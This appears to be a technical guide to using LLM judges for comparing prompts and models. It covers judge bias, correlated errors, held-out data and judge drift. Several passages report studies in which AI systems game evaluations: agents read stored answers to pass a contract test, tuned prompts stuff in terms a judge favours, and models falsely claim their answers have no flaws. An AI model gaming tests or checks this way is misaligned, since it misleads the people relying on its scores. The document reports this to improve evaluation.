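| Judges agree poorly with voters on single battles (median kappa below 0.6) but rank systems much as voters do (median tau above 0.8) | Not supported: median kappa was 0.22, but median tau was only 0.67 |
| A conclusion shared by two companies' judges is right more often than one judge's conclusion | Supported: 90 percent against 80 percent on average |
| A judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as human votes to reach a stable conclusion | Held for four of the five judges |
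| Judges disagree with the voter on the same battles more often than independent judges would | Supported: 15.8 percent of battles against an expected 3.5 percent |

Some LLM judges' mistakes on single outputs mostly canceled out in a ranking, but other judges' mistakes did not. The hypothesis that they would, which is a common defense of LLM judges, failed, and leaving out the worst judge raises the median tau only to 0.78.

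Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of the 33 pairings. The next table shows how many statistically significant conclusions each judge reached on those 23, and how many matched the voters' preference.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Conclusions reached | Conclusions matching voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
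| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pairing, so checking one against the other changed nothing. Checking Luna against either of them flagged six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and confirmed all seven correct ones.

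For a developer who started with Haiku, though, the same check would only have done harm. Luna confirmed eight of Haiku's 23 conclusions, so the developer would have discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one, which all three cheap judges agreed on. The average gain of ten percentage points came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and a developer without labels doesn't know which of the two judges needs filtering.

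### More verdicts from the wrong judge

Han and Kim also measured how many battles each judge needed. They took 23 pairings in which the voters' favorite had won at least 60 percent of the time and drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles from each. They counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95 percent of the samples favored the voters' favorite.

For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough to reach a stable correct answer on 22 of the 23 pairings. Eight of those pairings needed 50 or more human votes, so when these two judges shared the voters' preference, their verdicts were less noisy than individual human votes. Sonnet failed to reach a stable correct answer on six pairings at any sample size, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On those pairings the judge either favored the other system, which extra verdicts don't correct, or was too evenly split to show a preference.

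### Which companies' systems the judges favored

The judges' disagreements with voters followed a pattern. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the win rate of each company's systems was with each judge than with voters.

| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
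| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favored their own companies' systems. Haiku marked Anthropic's systems down, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's but strongly favored Anthropic's. All five rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. These preferences could move a system several places. Voters ranked the older Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Opus and Sonnet ranked it fourth.

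Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies but have almost the same preferences. Those preferences are also similar to the voters', who put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. The two judges therefore widened existing gaps, which would help them reach the voters' conclusions with few verdicts. This isn't proof of bias, because a judge with the voters' taste and steadier verdicts would produce the same figures. But the study doesn't show that Haiku and Flash-Lite would do as well on a comparison that an Anthropic system deserved to win.

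Vossler and colleagues' two-judge guarantee assumes that a judge treats all outputs alike, except possibly its own. Luna's preference for Anthropic also probably violates this assumption.

The larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual users do, but Han and Kim didn't test this. A higher price didn't guarantee closer agreement with people in Soumik's comparison of methods for reducing bias either. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, which agreed with the human labels 71.0 percent of the time at about $0.001 per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5 percent with the same method at about 15 times the cost. The difference in agreement could be chance, but it gives no reason to pay for the larger model.

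### How far the result carries

The main finding about replication depends on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet ran with low-effort reasoning. Luna might have done much better with reasoning on. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model that would have been the fourth cheap one. They dropped it after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, because using it would have meant opening another hosting account. Including it could have changed the average gain in either direction.

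The votes date from April to July 2025, so most of the judges are newer than the systems they assessed. Each battle has only one vote, which records a preference rather than which reply was correct. Nine systems is a small number to rank. Every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed disagreements would produce, so the rankings alone couldn't show that the errors were systematic. The evidence that they were comes from the preferences for particular companies. The nine systems also differ from one another far more than two prompt variants of one product usually do.

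### Disagreeing with people on the same items

The three cheap judges all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8 percent of those all three picked the reply the voter rejected. This looks like shared bias, but unusual votes could also produce it. If 15 percent of voters chose a reply that nearly everyone else would reject, three flawless judges would disagree with the vote in those battles. Han and Kim can't separate the two explanations with their data. Once the votes for each pairing were added up, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion, which is consistent with a lot of voter noise but doesn't rule out shared bias.

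The same problem affects a larger analysis that Arena published in September 2026. According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026 and agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user will prefer. The judges were not necessarily wrong in the other 39.4 percent of cases, since a second voter would also often have disagreed with the first. Self-preference may account for some of the disagreement, because the analysis included battles in which a judge had written one of the replies.

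Separating a judge's errors from noise in human votes takes many human labels per item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used three sets of language questions, with answers from 100 people for each question. In the main set, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven companies answered 1,000 questions from each set, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of the 100 people.

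Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4 votes, and adding more judges with that correlation can never raise the total above 2.6. Groups of ten people were worth between 4 and 5.8 votes on the three sets. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.46.

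The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the main set, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On the other two sets, and on 1,000 pairwise comparisons from RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Developers can't tell which judge is best without labels, but using a panel protects them from unknowingly choosing the worst one.

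The judges were more reliable when all nine agreed, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions of the main set and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of the questions where they all agreed.

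Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. On the main set, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the closest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. On the RewardBench comparisons, which are closer to what a developer does, same-company pairs were more alike by a wider margin, about 0.11. A second judge from a different company is therefore a better choice than one from the same company, but its errors are still far from independent of the first judge's.

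*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar overlap in a small exploratory test with 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got the same 15 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Given how often each model picked each option, chance would produce about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and also chose the same wrong option on ten. The models were answering questions, not judging, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few questions. But a judge that gets a question wrong tends to reject correct replies to it, and in this test models from two companies often chose the same wrong answer.

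Ding's main experiment tested a single model's agreement with itself, which is even weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 attempted each of these science questions 50 times, and when at least 80 percent of its attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

All these tests have short, fixed answers, so the overlap could be smaller or larger when judges assess open-ended replies. Shared mistakes distort a comparison only if they favor one system, and many don't. In Fiedler's biology comparison they did favor one, and judges from Mistral and Google both put Gemma 3 behind when it was actually ahead. A developer who used the second judge to confirm the first would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

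### Weighting judges by reliability

A simple majority treats a poor judge's vote like anyone else's. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a way to give better judges more weight without human labels. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry model and works from the probability that each judge gives to each output being better, averaged over both orders. It assumes that judge k prefers output i to output j with probability:

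P = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

Each output has a quality score s, which is the same for all judges. Each judge has its own σ, which is higher when the judge is less able to tell better outputs from worse ones. If one output's score is 1 higher than another's, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer it 88 percent of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 only 62 percent of the time. The method estimates all the scores and σ values together, and it gives the first judge's comparisons four times as much weight as the second's when estimating the scores.

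A judge gets a high σ if its probabilities don't fit any single ranking well. One symptom is a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Qian and colleagues found that σ closely tracked how often each judge produced cycles. On standard test sets for generated text, BT-σ consistently did better than averaging the judges, and also better than a method that uses human labels to adjust each judge's confidence.

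This addresses the problem of one erratic judge. It would probably have helped in Han and Kim's study, where Luna was the least consistent judge both when the replies swapped places and when the same prompt was repeated. But ranking the other judges by consistency would have put them in the wrong order. Opus gave the same verdict in both orders in 89 percent of battles and Haiku in 83 percent, yet Haiku was much closer to the voters.

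A judge that always prefers the longer reply never produces a cycle, so a lack of cycles doesn't rule out bias. If several judges share that preference, the ranking that best fits their verdicts will partly reflect length, and BT-σ would then give the most weight to the judges that follow length most closely. A developer with only two prompt variants can't check for cycles at all, because each question gives just one pair of replies and a cycle needs at least three replies.

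Kohli tested other weighting methods on the nine-judge panels. One estimated each judge's error rates using only the pattern of agreement among the judges, and another weighted the judges by their accuracy on labeled questions. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, and on the main set the method that used no labels did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Kohli didn't test BT-σ, but expects any weighting scheme to have the same limit. The two papers are compatible, because weighting can improve on a plain average and still leave most of the shared error in place.

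### Acting on agreement and disagreement

When two judges each find a significant winner and the winners differ, at least one judge is very probably biased on that comparison. Haiku and Luna contradicted each other this way on six of the 23 pairings. Adding test questions won't resolve such a conflict, and a third judge may share one side's bias, so human labels are most useful here. But when one judge finds a clear winner and the other finds no significant difference, as happened with Luna on nine pairings, the second judge may be too weak to detect a real gap, or the test may be too small.

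A developer can find out which of two judges is better by having people label questions on which the judges picked different replies. Questions on which they agree count equally for or against both. If the better judge is right on 70 percent of the disputed questions, 25 labels will identify it about 98 percent of the time, and at two minutes each they take less than an hour. To find out whether that judge is good enough, the developer needs labels on a random sample of all the questions, including those on which the two agreed.

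Agreement between two judges justifies some extra confidence when a new prompt changes little in the replies besides a fact. If the prompt also changes their length or tone, both judges may favor the new style, so their agreement should count as little more than one judge's opinion.

The choice of judges can also decide the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented the families equally. A developer who keeps trying judges until one agrees with the first will often find one, so it's best to choose the second judge before seeing the first judge's results.

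## Choosing between prompts and the need for held-out data

A developer who tries enough prompts will find one that scores well, just as one who tries enough judges will find one that agrees with human labels. Part of the winning prompt's lead will be luck, and part may come from the judge's biases. Testing the winner on held-out data corrects for the luck, but any biases will remain if the same judge does the scoring.

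### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a shop's support bot answers questions about returns accurately but often leaves customers unsure what to do next. A developer writes prompt B, which tells the bot to end each reply with a concrete next step, and wants to know whether B beats the current prompt, A. She has 500 past customer messages.

She writes the rubric before running either prompt, so that the replies can't influence it. It lists both criteria that need a judge and requirements that code can check, such as a link to the returns policy. It should include things the bot already does well, because a new prompt can break requirements that nobody scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three programs that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a single score. On one set of factual questions, exact-match accuracy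 rose by 21 to 34 points, while valid citations, which didn't count towards the score, fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. The new prompts made the model reason before answering, so many responses hit a 200-token limit before reaching the answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this problem disappeared and accuracy rose further.

Next she sets aside 200 messages as held-out data and works with the other 300. Near-identical messages have to stay on the same side of the split, or she could test an edit on a copy of the message that prompted it. If the system can read files, she also has to keep the expected answers where it can't read them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found stored answers to a contract-analysis test and passed all 47 cases. Without access to those files, the pass rate was 68 percent.

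Both prompts then answer the 300 messages, using the same model version, settings and policy text. The judge marks each reply pass or fail without seeing which prompt produced it. (In a pairwise comparison, it would see each pair in both orders.)

| Judge's verdicts | Messages |
|---|---|
| Both replies pass | 216 |
| Only B's reply passes | 30 |
| Only A's reply passes | 15 |
| Both replies fail | 39 |

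Prompt A passes on 77 percent of the 300 messages and prompt B on 82 percent. The five-point gap comes from the 45 messages on which the verdicts differ. Because both prompts were tested on the same messages, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points. It would be about 3.3 points if each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 300.

The developer should read both replies to those 45 messages without knowing which prompt produced each reply, which takes about three hours at two minutes per reply. Suppose she finds that in eight of B's 30 wins, B's reply offers a service the shop doesn't provide, such as a courier pickup, and that the judge missed this. Without those eight wins, B's lead shrinks from 15 messages to seven. The judge may also have missed differences among the other 255 messages, so the score isn't fully corrected, but she now knows what to fix and adds a line to B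 that forbids inventing services.

Reading outputs also exposes faults in the test software. Wahi describes a program that was tuning a judge's instructions and replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software recorded each one as a 3 out of 5. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the program selected the broken prompt.

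The developer has edited B in response to the 300 messages, so it is now a different prompt. She runs A and the new B once on the 200 held-out messages. If the verdicts again differ on 15 percent of messages, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the test can reliably detect a lead of about eight points but not one of two or three. If B does badly, she can keep working on it. But once a held-out result has influenced an edit, the held-out messages become development data, and the next confirmation needs new ones.

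### A better prompt for one task can be worse for another

The developer should also look at the results for each type of task separately, as the full results of Commey's experiment show. Code did all the checking, so a judge's preferences can't explain these results. The table shows how many of the 30 cases per task passed under four of the five prompts. It omits the fifth, which added a short instruction to the original prompt and had almost no effect on the results.

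| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt | New guidance that preserves the task's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, answers with citations | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
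| Qwen 2.5, following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules that hurt Qwen's answers with citations also raised its passes on data extraction from 4 to 22. Qwen's total across all three tasks only fell from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a developer who looked only at the total would have thought the rules made almost no difference. A different prompt worked best for Qwen on each task.

The drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be sampling noise, but many of the smaller differences could be. Half the citation cases were variants that Commey generated from templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 separate questions would. The code checked for citation markers and expected words but didn't check whether the source supported the answer. The experiment shows that a generic improvement can cause serious harm, but it covered only two small models, so it can't establish how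 often this happens.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a developer tests ten prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80 percent, and picks the one that scores highest. With about 180 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so some prompts will score above 80 percent by luck. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The chosen prompt will therefore score about 84.6 percent on average, which is 4.6 points above its true pass rate.

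| Equally good prompts tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

Picking the best prompt overstates its score less when all the prompts answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every score together. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten prompts appears about 3.3 points better than it is.

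A fresh set of questions removes this bias because the luck that made the prompt win doesn't carry over. On new questions, the winner's score is as likely to be too low as too high, and it averages 80 percent. The score is still imprecise if the fresh set is small. The developer should confirm only one prompt. If she tests three equally good finalists on the fresh set and reports the best score, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, assuming each score again has a standard error of 3 points.

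Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible. Suppose the true quality of the ten prompts has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer then appears about 5.5 points better than average but is really about 1.7 points better. The developer has probably made a good choice, but she'd be wrong to expect the full 5.5 points, or to accept a slower and more expensive prompt to get them.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real system in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA, a program in which one model does a few tasks under the current prompt and a second model reads the results and proposes a revision. GEPA used 24 training tasks to revise the agent's prompts and 24 validation tasks to choose among seven versions. LLM judges scored the agent's citations, but a wrong answer received zero regardless of its citations. The researchers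 then tested the original and winning versions on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set.

| | Original prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The improvement was real, but the validation tasks overstated it by a factor of about 2.6. Based on the held-out results, the standard error of the gain is roughly 0.065 with 24 tasks and 0.014 with 500. When the researchers rescored the two versions, the winner answered all 24 validation tasks correctly and the original answered 21. Those three tasks could account for about half the validation gain. The original prompts also scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, so a developer has to run the old prompt on the held-out data too, rather than compare the winner's held-out score with the old prompt's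 validation score.

Two repeats of the whole process gave validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147, and held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Having the judges score everything three times during tuning didn't increase the held-out gain, and repeated scoring can't make a set of 24 tasks more representative.

A very small held-out set is little help. Wahi's largest test had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, and tuning raised their pass rates by 11.1 and 10.5 points respectively. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi regards the result as good evidence that the improvement carried over. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi concedes that they could reveal only gross failures.

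### Tuning a prompt to the judge

If an LLM judge gives higher scores to answers with headings, a prompt that produces headings will win on both the development questions and the held-out ones. Held-out questions can't reveal this bias because the same judge grades them.

Uniform leniency does no harm here either, as Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The danger comes from errors that favor a particular kind of output, because repeated revision can make that kind more common. In one of Wahi's production systems, which flagged problems in contracts, a judge compared the system's explanations with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so a tuning program rewrote the prompt to put them in every explanation. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at finding problems. The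 judge would probably have given similarly high scores to explanations of contracts not used in tuning.

A developer who edits a prompt by hand after reading the judge's explanations is doing the same thing more slowly.

One way to check for this is to score the result with a judge that wasn't used in the tuning. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They tuned prompts for four models, once with feedback from Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and once with feedback from DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. The tuning used 60 questions to find faults and 240 to choose between prompts. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 held-out questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

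| Model answering | Qwen's score, tuned with Qwen | Qwen's score, tuned with DeepSeek | DeepSeek's score, tuned with DeepSeek | DeepSeek's score, tuned with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.2 | +4.7 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +12.1 |

Every gain remained when the other judge did the scoring. If tuning had mainly fitted the prompts to one judge's preferences, each judge would have scored the prompts tuned with its own feedback highest. That happened only for gpt-oss-120b. For the other three models, both judges gave higher scores to the prompts tuned with Qwen's feedback. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's feedback, which led to narrow instructions about particular points of law. They recommend tuning with a lenient judge, but one tuning run per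 combination and two judges are too little evidence for a general rule.

In other experiments, gains also persisted when the judge changed. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared two tuning methods that both used Llama 3.3 as the judge and found that the better method kept its lead under judges from other model families. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the OpenAI judges in the research-agent experiment, the gain was 0.129 instead of 0.069, though on only 12 tasks.

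Given these results, most tuning gains are probably not specific to one judge. The results are much weaker evidence that people would notice the improvement, because judges from different companies share many errors. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and thought the legal analysis had improved, but every improved answer was also longer. None of these experiments had people grade enough outputs to measure the gain independently.

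A modest number of human labels is most valuable here. The developer can show people pairs of replies to held-out inputs, one from the old prompt and one from the tuned prompt, unlabeled and in random order. If they prefer the tuned prompt's reply in 60 of 100 pairs, that is two standard errors above an even split. Reading the 200 replies takes about seven hours at two minutes each.

### Read the winning prompt

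Reading the tuned prompt is even quicker and often reveals a shortcut. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA to tune prompts on three tasks whose scoring had loopholes. In one, the model had to build a chain of words and list possible flaws in its own answer. An LLM judge read the whole response, so the model could score higher by claiming it had found no flaws.

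Tuning generally raised the flawed score and lowered a separate measure of true quality. Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain language. When a model deleted those instructions, the flawed score fell and true quality rose. Real cases may be harder to spot, because most of the experiments told GEPA to look for loopholes, and the researchers told the deleting model which trick to remove.

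How often shortcuts appear also depends on the tuning method. In *PrefPO* (2026), an LLM judge flagged 86 percent of prompts from one method and 37 percent from another as gaming the criteria. It also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, so some of its flags were probably false alarms.

A winning prompt may contain a suspicious passage that didn't produce its gain. Nearly half the words in the research agent's winning prompts were answers to training questions. The gain on those questions was only 0.090, about the same as on held-out topics, so the memorized answers seem to have contributed nothing. The useful changes were general rules, such as checking that a cited page supports the specific claim. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized answers and tested the shorter prompts on 100 held-out tasks. The shorter prompts gained 0.047 and the full prompts gained 0.083, a difference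 that could have been due to chance. A developer who finds something odd in a winning prompt can delete it and run the comparison again.

GEPA improved held-out results by an average of 0.075 when it received separate feedback on each aspect of the citations, but lowered them by an average of 0.021 when it received only a single overall score. Each average comes from only two tuning runs. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a single score doesn't show the model proposing revisions what went wrong.

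### Large gaps and close rankings

Changing the judge tends to preserve large differences between versions of a system but often reorders versions with similar scores. *Follow the Entities* (2026) compared six methods of searching a document collection, with GPT-5.5 answering from the material each method found. Two judges from different companies ranked the same method first on all five measures. Their full rankings were identical on three measures, but on one of the others they disagreed about the order of four of the 15 pairs of methods.

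*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) found a sharper contrast in a study of 450 configurations of a question-answering system. The configurations differed in how they found, selected and checked documents. GPT-5.1 wrote every answer and also judged the answers, estimating what share of each one's claims the documents supported. Four complete set-ups scored 0.52, 0.74, 0.91 and 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, gave different scores but ranked the set-ups in the same order.

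The researchers then took 12 similar configurations and had two LLM judges compare 123 pairs of them, mostly pairs with nearly equal pointwise scores. The judges called a tie 79 percent of the time. The ranking from these comparisons had a correlation of −0.36 with the pointwise ranking. With only 12 configurations, the negative correlation could be chance, but a developer would still have had little reason to trust the top configuration from either ranking.

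The gap between the top two set-ups and the third remained when the judge was changed, but most of it may have come from the prompt and not from the more elaborate document search. The top two used a prompt that asked for a supporting passage for each claim, while the other two asked for one concise sentence. In a separate test, changing only this prompt raised scores by 0.16 to 0.18. Subtracting that from the top two scores leaves both at about 0.74, level with the third set-up. The prompt can't explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.74, because both of those set-ups used the one-sentence version.

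The measure also penalized length. When the researchers varied only how much detail the prompt requested, average scores were 0.82 for short answers and 0.64 for long ones, because longer answers contain more claims that could be unsupported. A prompt that requests detail would therefore score badly on this measure, even though many pairwise judges would favor it.

### Ranking many prompts against one baseline

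A developer with ten prompts to test may compare each one with the current prompt and rank them by win rate. This takes fewer comparisons than testing every pair, but it assumes that the prompt with the highest win rate would also beat the others directly.

Ranking prompts by comparing each one with a baseline fails when a judge's verdicts are non-transitive, meaning they form a cycle. This can happen when the verdicts depend on different qualities in different pairs. The judge might prefer A to B for warmth, B to C for brevity, and C to A for detail. A's rank then depends on which prompt is the baseline.

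Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a case in which two systems swapped ranks when the baseline changed. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o won 68 percent of comparisons and an early GPT-4 Turbo won 67 percent. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72 percent and GPT-4o still won 68 percent. When the two were compared directly, each won about half the time.

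GPT-4 Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on about 4 percent of test questions when the three systems it judged were far apart in quality, and on 8.5 percent when they were close, as prompt variants usually are. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21 to 23 percent of questions in every case. These contradictions mostly disappeared in the overall results. When each pair was judged in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three systems that beat one another in a circle.

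Win rates against a baseline can mislead even when every verdict is consistent. Suppose that on 40 of 100 messages the judge ranks A first, the current prompt second and B third, and that on the other 60 it ranks B first, A second and the current prompt third. A beats the current prompt on all 100 messages and B beats it on only 60, but B beats A on 60. The win rates against the current prompt don't show the choice between A, which is safer because it improves every reply, and B, which gives the best reply more often but makes 40 replies worse.

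Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley-Terry model avoids relying on a single baseline. In Xu and colleagues' test with 20 systems, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. As a compromise that needs fewer comparisons, a developer with ten prompts can use the baseline to find two or three finalists, compare those directly on the development questions, and save the held-out data for the winner and the current prompt.

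## Can a score drop after a model swap be read as a regression?

A score drop after a model swap is evidence of a regression only if the developer has ruled out a change in the judge, harder test inputs and chance as causes.

A team that scores live traffic can easily overlook changes in the inputs. Suppose a support bot passes 90 percent of ordinary returns and 60 percent of warranty claims. If warranty claims rise from 30 to 50 percent of messages from one month to another, its overall pass rate falls from 81 to 75 percent, although the bot is no worse at either task. Testing the old and new models on the same stored messages, with the same policy text, prevents changes in the inputs from affecting the comparison.

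The developer can rule out the judge as the cause of the drop only if the judge is pinned, meaning that its model version, prompt, rubric and settings all stay fixed and on record. Sometimes pinning isn't possible because the provider has retired the old judge model.

### When the model and the judge have both changed

Suppose the old model scored 80 under the old judge, and the new model scores 74 under a new one. This looks like a six-point loss. But the developer kept the old model's outputs, and when the new judge rescores them, they get 73. The six points then split into two parts:

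74 − 80 = (74 − 73) + (73 − 80) = 1 − 7

By the new judge's standard, the model gained one point, but changing the judge lowered the score by seven. The developer can work this out only if they stored the old outputs as well as the score, because the old score of 80 can't be converted to the new judge's scale without them. Rerunning the old model is a poor substitute because it may write different replies.

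If the old judge is still available, it can score the new outputs too. Suppose it gives them 78:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 80 | 73 |
| New model's outputs | 78 | 74 |

The old judge's scores now show a two-point loss, and the new judge's show a one-point gain. Both differences may be noise, since one point on 200 prompts is two prompts. If they persist on a much larger test, the judges disagree about which model is better, and the developer needs human labels to decide which is right. A single judge may also make different errors on the two models, as Fiedler's biology comparison showed.

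### What pinning leaves unfixed

A pinned judge can still give different verdicts on the same outputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat the same evaluations ten times at temperature 0. The chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

Most of this noise averaged out. The judges compared ten models with a fixed baseline on hundreds of prompts, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline reversed between runs. The limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty than the noise did. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers to 500 prompts, six of the nine neighboring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. The count was still six after Ayyagari removed the judge's run-to-run noise from the calculation, so a perfectly repeatable judge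 would not have separated more pairs.

Pinning also depends on the provider. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a new version, so a developer should record the exact version where one is available. The provider may still withdraw that version. The study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lost access to one of its 12 judges partway through, when the provider classed it as a legacy model. A team can avoid this risk by using an open-weight judge and storing its own copy.

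### Using an anchor set to detect a changed judge

An anchor set is a fixed collection of stored outputs that the developer has the judge rescore at regular intervals. Because product changes don't affect these outputs, a shift in their scores larger than the judge's usual noise means that the judge has changed.

Sunkavalli's study shows how large such shifts can be. The judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, using the same rubric throughout.

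| Change of judge | Average shift on the same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that scored last year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6 would have seen a 133-point decline even if the students wrote equally well in both years. Rescoring 20 essays under both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays.

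Pass/fail verdicts carry less information than scores on a 1,000-point scale, so they require more anchors. If a new judge changes 17 percent of verdicts and lowers the pass rate by seven points, a developer needs about 270 anchors for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

Anchors can show that a judge has changed even without human labels. Labels help determine whether the change moved the judge's verdicts closer to people's or further away.

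*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used an anchor set to monitor a simulated product continuously. Each simulation had a stream of 1,200 items, and the judge or the product changed after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 human-labeled anchors after every fifth item. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moved away from its starting value, the monitor attributed the change to the judge.

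When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. It never flagged the product as the cause, but that was partly because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responded only to falling scores.

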